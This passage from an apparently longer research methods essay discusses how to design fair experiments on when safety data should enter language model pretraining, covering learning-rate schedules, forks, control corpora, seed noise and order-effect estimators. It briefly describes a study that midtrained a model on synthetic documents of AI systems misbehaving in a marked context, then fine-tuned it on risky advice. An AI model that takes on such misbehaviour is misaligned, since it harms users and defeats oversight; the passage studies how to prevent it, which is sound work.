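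Adding general text to the tail changes what the tail tests. A tail of pure chemistry or code shows whether the target behaviour survives a narrow specialization, while a tail with a lot of general text is milder and closer to continued pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports the effects of mixing pretraining text into the updates of a reinforcement learning stage. The mixing lowered the loss on held-out pretraining text in all eight configurations and raised the average on general benchmarks in seven of them, always by less than 0.7 points, but it reduced reasoning accuracy in most comparisons. If only one arm's tail included general text, the arms' scores would differ for that reason alone.

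The source of the replayed text can also make the arms' later training unequal. Developers naturally draw it from the pretraining mix, which in an early-exposure arm contains the target data. Replay would then show the early arm its safety text again during the tail, leaving almost no gap since its last exposure, while the late arm got only web text. The experimenter should draw the replayed text from the general corpus without the target data and use the same documents for every arm.

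## Choosing the set of arms and reading the result

Matched learning rates, matched doses, forks and common tails each remove one difference between the arms but leave others. An experimenter can combine them so that each remaining explanation predicts a different pattern of scores. The plan below is only an illustration of this, using round numbers.

### Three runs under two schedules

A control run trains on 100B tokens of general text. One fork branches off at 10B tokens and another at 79B. Each fork trains on 1B tokens of target data in place of the next 1B tokens of general text, then continues with the same documents as the control run, in the same order, until 100B tokens. The experimenter trains all three models once with a learning rate that decays linearly to zero and once with a constant rate. Setting the constant rate to half the decaying schedule's peak gives both schedules the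 same summed learning rate.

The control run uses 100B tokens, the early fork another 90B and the late fork 21B. That makes 211B per schedule and 422B for both. With three seeds, the total is about 1.27T tokens. A seed is the number that fixes the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Each seed needs its own control run, so that the repeats aren't all forks of one checkpoint.

This plan takes a lot of compute, but not an unreasonable amount. The 3-billion-parameter pretraining runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07T tokens, mostly with a single run per setting. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the plan would take roughly 46,000 GPU hours, based on the compute use that Tice and colleagues report.

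Suppose the experimenter tests every model at 80B and 100B tokens. The early window closed at 11B and the late one at 80B, so the early and late gaps are 69B and 0 at the first test and 89B and 20B at the second, and no two match. To get equal gaps, the experimenter also has to test the early fork at 11B and 31B, using saved checkpoints, which takes no extra pretraining.

| Early fork tested at | Late fork tested at | What the pair shares | What differs |
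|---|---|---|---|
| 80B | 80B | end point | gap (69B and 0) |
| 100B | 100B | end point | gap (89B and 20B) |
| 11B | 80B | gap (0) | total training (11B and 80B) |
| 31B | 100B | gap (20B) | total training (31B and 100B) |

No pair of arms matches on everything, and no choice of test points could change that, because start, window and gap always add up to the total training. Under the decaying schedule, even the equal 20B-token gaps differ in effect. The early fork's gap is equivalent to 15.8B tokens at the peak rate, and the late fork's to 2B. At the constant rate, both are equivalent to 10B.

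The control run also needs a test at all four points, because the comparison uses each fork's score minus the control's score after the same number of tokens. That makes ten tests per schedule and seed, or 60 in all. Measures that work on a base model, such as the loss on unseen documents of the same kind, avoid a round of post-training for every test. They also work better at 11B tokens, when the model is still weak.

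The plan gives both forks the same dose, so it can't show how the score depends on dose. To measure that, the experimenter needs two more forks in which the target data makes up only a quarter of the 1B window. These forks add 111B tokens per schedule and seed.

### From pattern to conclusion

It helps to check that the target data had an effect before comparing the forks with each other. If neither fork differs from the control just after its window, the dose was too small or the model couldn't learn from the data, and a tie between the forks gives no information about timing.

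| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The late fork leads at 100B under the decaying rate, but the lead vanishes at the constant rate | The schedule produced the lead. Little training at a high rate followed the late text, so little of it was overwritten. |
| The late fork leads at 100B, but the lead vanishes when the early fork is tested after the same 20B gap | Recency. The early text worked about as well and then faded. |
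| The score follows the dose, and forks with equal doses score alike | Timing doesn't matter here, and a lead for an arm with more data is a dose effect. |
| The early fork leads at the constant rate, after the same gap and with the same dose | The model's state when the data arrived probably matters. |

When the difference between the forks vanishes, both may still be clearly above the control, or both may have fallen back to its level. In the second case, the later training erased the effect in both forks, and the comparison can't show which timing was better.

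The early fork's lead would be most convincing if it also appeared at the shared 100B end point, where recency works against the early fork. By that point, the model has trained on 89B tokens after the early text but only 20B after the late text.

The three checks can rule out the learning rate, the dose and the gap, but they can't identify which of the remaining differences makes a 10B-token model respond differently from a 79B-token model. The older model has learned more, has larger weights and a differently shaped loss surface, and has already been trained on far more text on related subjects. No control run can remove these differences and still compare early with late training, because together they make up the model's development, which is what the hypothesis says matters.

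### What the control model should read

In the plan, the control trains on ordinary text while the forks train on target data. If the target data consists of synthetic documents, it differs from the control's text in subject, style, format and often in how many times each document is repeated. A control corpus with the same style and format removes some of these differences.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, show how much this can change a result. They wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed post-training data without adopting the bad behaviour in it. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model on synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a context marked by a new token. Then they fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that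 context, and tested it without the marker.

The documents about unsafe behaviour reduced misaligned answers by an average of 31.5 points on advice questions and 20.25 points on broader tests, compared with a model that had no such midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues also made three control corpora with the same document generator. In the special context, the AI system relates every question to baking in one corpus and brings up the Golden Gate Bridge in another. In the third, it behaves just as well inside the context as outside.

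These control corpora also reduced misaligned answers, by an average of 9.33 points on advice questions and 13.33 points on the broader tests. That is about 30% and about two thirds of the reductions from the real corpora, so those shares didn't require any documents about unsafe behaviour. The models may have learned from any of the corpora that behaviour depends on context. With a 550-billion-parameter model, the control corpora did about as well as the real ones. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the 120-billion-parameter model, the controls failed to contain the misbehaviour, so the share of the effect that control corpora account for also depends on the later training.

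Another control tested the system prompt by giving one model the same prompts during fine-tuning but no special documents beforehand. Its misalignment didn't fall.

Each corpus had the same budget of 600M midtraining tokens, half of it replayed pretraining text. The corpora on a single unsafe topic had only 81M to 90M distinct tokens each, so the model trained on each of them 3.3 to 3.7 times. It trained on each control corpus about twice, and on the combined corpus of all three unsafe topics a little more than once. The combined corpus was the only one that worked in every reinforcement learning run. That could be due to its range of topics, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, or to its larger number of distinct documents.

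In a stage-order comparison, each fork needs a partner trained on a control corpus at the same point, because documents in an unusual style may affect a model more early in training than late, whatever they are about. The experiments by Lu and colleagues give this concern some support, since synthetic textbook prose protected refusal on two of three benchmarks. The partners add 111B tokens per schedule and seed, which brings the plan with three seeds to about 1.93T tokens.

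#### When sorting the data changes the subject

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* shows why reordering the same documents doesn't avoid the problem, even though nothing enters or leaves the corpus. Elgaar and Amiri cut The Pile, the open text collection used to train the Pythia models, into fixed samples of 2,048 tokens and sorted them by word frequency, by the age at which people typically learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. Only the order of the samples differed between models.

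The Pile combines web pages, code, medical abstracts and other sources, which differ in vocabulary. Sorting by word frequency put more code and programming questions early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web text late. An apparent effect of difficulty could therefore come from the subject of the text the model saw last.

Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the order by verb variety and found that much of the accuracy advantage disappeared. This shows that the direction matters but not why, because the reversed run also reverses the order of the sources. They say their experiments don't separate verb variety from source order. To separate them, an experimenter could sort the samples within each source and draw from all sources in constant proportions throughout. A safety corpus has the same problem if the early arm gets the simple documents and the late arm gets the long case studies,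 because the arms then differ in content as well as timing.

### What error bars leave out

Many papers report error bars over test questions or prompts. These measure how much the score would change with different questions, but not how much it would change if the developers trained the model again.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, scored many variants and interpreted the differences. They then retrained one variant twice, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured. The benchmark's sampling error was only about 3.4 points either way, so an error bar over questions would have missed most of the noise.

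Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network, so their numbers don't transfer to pretraining. Two other experiments are closer to pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) estimates run-to-run variation with little extra compute by taking a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its 160B-token run and finishing it three times, each time on different data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* repeats one 3-billion-parameter setting with three seeds.

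| What changed between the three runs | Average score | A narrower score |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the last 10% of pretraining | 55.5 to 55.7 | easy science questions: 73.8 to 75.1 |
| Seed for pretraining | 54.0 to 54.5 | gain in grammar from the method: −0.3 to +0.9 |
| Seed for fine-tuning on Greek | 68.7 to 76.4 | logic: 35.6 to 56.2 |

Averages over many benchmarks are fairly stable in pretraining, while results on single skills vary more and can change sign. A refusal rate is a narrow score, so its noise is probably closer to the last column. The estimate from the final 10% is also likely too low for whole runs, because the three models shared the first 90% of their training.

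Noise also depends on the measure. In the Greek experiment, all three seeds produced models that reasoned in Greek essentially every time, but their accuracy differed widely. An experimenter therefore has to estimate the noise on the measure the comparison will use.

#### How many seeds an effect needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score between runs that differ only in seed, and $\Delta$ the true difference between two arms. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, gives the usual formula for the number of runs per arm:

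$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires four runs per arm if the effect is twice as large as the noise, 16 if it is as large as the noise, and 63 if it is half as large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that a 90% chance requires about 11 runs for a 6.3-point effect and 40 for a 3.2-point effect.

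Even those figures are uncertain, because $\sigma$ is estimated from only three runs. The estimate is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 runs if $\sigma$ were at the low end of that interval and about 400 if it were at the high end.

Sweeney tested how often a single run per arm gives a misleading result by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixes of math and code, with 25 random data orders for each mix and each learning rate.

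| Learning rate | Average difference in loss | Difference relative to the noise | Share of single-run comparisons with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | +0.00159 | 1.43 | 16.5% |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | +0.00083 | 0.49 | 33.0% |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | −0.00127 | 0.30 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, a comparison with one run per arm gives a nearly random result. The average difference also changes sign there, but it is only as large as its standard error, about 0.0012 with 25 runs per side. The sign change is therefore weak evidence of the kind of reversal that a stage-order comparison should look for.

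The noise grew almost fourfold from the lowest to the highest learning rate, and Sweeney's theory explains part of this. AdamW's running average spreads each gradient over the following steps, so the last gradients in a stretch of training have had little effect by the time it ends. In a 16-step example, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 at the end and the last has 0.100. Shuffling the same batches therefore changes the resulting parameters by an amount proportional to the learning rate, not to its square as with plain SGD. Over a long run, repeated shuffling can average out much of this effect.

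For a stage-order comparison, this suggests that the arm with the higher learning rate in its window may have noisier results. The arms may also differ in noise because the late fork shares 79B of its 100B tokens with the control run, while the early fork shares only 10B. Subtracting the control's score cancels much of the variation between seeds for the late fork. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), 124-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds had loss curves 4.3 to 9 times as far apart as models that shared both seeds and had matched effective learning rates. Sharing a start can therefore reduce noise a lot, but probably not equally for both forks.

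The plan calls for at least three seeds, which is still a small number. With three paired differences, the average difference is significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test only if it exceeds about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences. Four pairs of tests under two schedules make eight comparisons. If these were independent and timing had no effect, the chance that at least one would look significant is about one in three. The experimenter should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing the scores.

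A small model makes it possible to run more seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, and found that some runs were outliers. With one run per arm, an outlier can't be distinguished from an effect of timing.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) compared data orders at a constant learning rate, which removes one confound. But the main experiments used only one 500-million-parameter model per setting, trained on 10B tokens. Most easy-to-hard orders led until about 4B tokens, and then the lead narrowed. The best order by vocabulary diversity had a peak score 1.8% above the random baseline. That score comes from the best checkpoint of one of six tested orderings, so we would expect some lead by chance even if order didn't matter.

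### Estimating order effects without retraining

Repeated training takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to calculate the effect of a new order from a run they already have. The simplest method uses the formula for swapping two single steps, $\eta^2(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) derives it under the assumption that the Hessians change slowly nearby, and shows that it also works for a chosen block of parameters. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) checked it numerically on every model it studied and found a ratio of measured to predicted difference between 0.99 and 1.00 for learning rates up to 0.01. But the formula is exact only for a single small step with plain SGD, and a window of target data takes hundreds of steps.

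Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, developed a method for whole orders, called FUT. They train the model once in a reference order and save the parameters $\theta_t$ after every batch. Then they compute the update $\Gamma(\theta_t, B)$ that the Adam optimizer would make at each checkpoint for each batch $B$, along with how that update changes as the parameters move. To estimate the parameters $\gamma_t$ under a new order, they follow it batch by batch:

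$$\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma_t - \eta\,\Gamma(\theta_t, B) - \eta\,(\gamma_t-\theta_t)\,\nabla\Gamma(\theta_t, B).$$

The middle term is the update computed on the reference run. The last term corrects it for how far the new run has moved from the reference run. A second version, FUT++, adds a correction that depends on the square of that distance.

The method makes several approximations:

- The new run must stay close enough to the reference run for one or two correction terms to suffice.
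- The derivation uses a single learning rate $\eta$ for the whole run.
- The optimizer's running averages come from the reference run, although the new order would have produced different ones.
- Differences between neighboring checkpoints stand in for second derivatives, and random projections compress the stored terms.

Yang and colleagues tested it on a 636-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text, divided into 8 to 256 batches. For each number of batches, they trained the model on ten random orders and compared the true perplexity (a measure of prediction error) with the estimate. Their baseline was a random guess between the lowest and highest true values, which was off by 0.02 to 0.09 on average. The table gives each version's error as a share of the baseline's error.

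| Batches | FUT | FUT++ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 41% |
| 16 | 71% | 77% |
| 32 | 78% | 52% |
| 64 | 69% | 50% |
| 128 | 65% | 49% |
| 256 | 44% | 78% |

FUT and FUT++ both beat the random guess every time, but a random guess is easy to beat. If the true values are spread evenly over their range, always guessing the midpoint would give about three quarters of the random guess's error. FUT's error is between 65% and 80% of the random guess's in five of the six rows, so in those rows it does about as well as guessing the midpoint. FUT++ roughly halves the random guess's error in four rows and is no better than the midpoint in the other two.

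The estimates were more useful for finding a good order. Yang and colleagues used them to choose an order, then trained the model in it. With 256 batches, the order that FUT++ chose gave a perplexity of 1.3178, against 1.3696 for a random order. With 16 batches, the gain was tiny.

In a stage-order comparison, the method needs an update for every pair of checkpoint and batch, so with $T$ batches the preparation takes about $T^2$ gradient computations, as many as retraining the model in $T$ different orders. Yang and colleagues report a speedup of up to 132.6 times when they compare many orders, but an experimenter with two or three arms might as well train them. The method is also least reliable when order has a large, lasting effect, because the runs then move far apart and the correction terms become inaccurate. Yang and colleagues measured only perplexity, not behaviour.

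### Whether matched runs are still realistic

A developer could object that the fully matched experiment no longer resembles how anyone would build a model. Few developers pretrain at a constant learning rate to the end, because the resulting model has a higher loss. The 100B-token runs are also short. The protection that Lu and colleagues found nearly disappeared when their 500M-token window followed 4T tokens of training, so an effect found in a small matched run may not matter in a full-scale one. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their method on the 120-billion-parameter model, and the same settings weren't consistently effective at 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

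The objection is strongest when it concerns scale, but an unmatched experiment on a small model has the same problem. Matching itself reduces realism mainly through the learning rate, and the plan keeps the decaying schedule alongside the constant one. The comparison at 100B tokens under the decaying schedule is the practical one, and a developer with that pipeline can act on it without looking at the other tests.

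Stopping there is a problem because pipelines change. If late safety text works better because the learning rate is nearly zero afterwards, a developer who raises the rate again for midtraining could lose the benefit without knowing why. The constant-rate runs would have revealed this risk. Unmatched results like those of Tice and colleagues or Sam and colleagues are fair for the pipelines that produced them, but they provide little basis for predicting results in the next one.

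If the budget doesn't cover the whole plan, it seems better to run the realistic schedule with several seeds than to run both schedules once, because a single run per arm isn't enough to support any row of the pattern table.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- How many tokens came between each arm's window and the test, and at what learning rates?
- What was the learning rate inside each window, and does the ranking hold under another schedule?
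- How many target-data tokens did each arm see, how many were distinct, and how concentrated were they?
- What did the control model read instead, and did it have the same style, format and number of repeats?
- Did every arm get the same later training, including any replayed text?
- Do the error bars cover test prompts, post-training seeds or whole runs from different starting parameters? Is the effect larger than the variation between runs?
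- Did the researchers test the models at more than one point after the window?
- Does the paper claim that one stage works best in its own pipeline, or that a model's age changes how it learns? The second claim needs a satisfactory answer to every question above.
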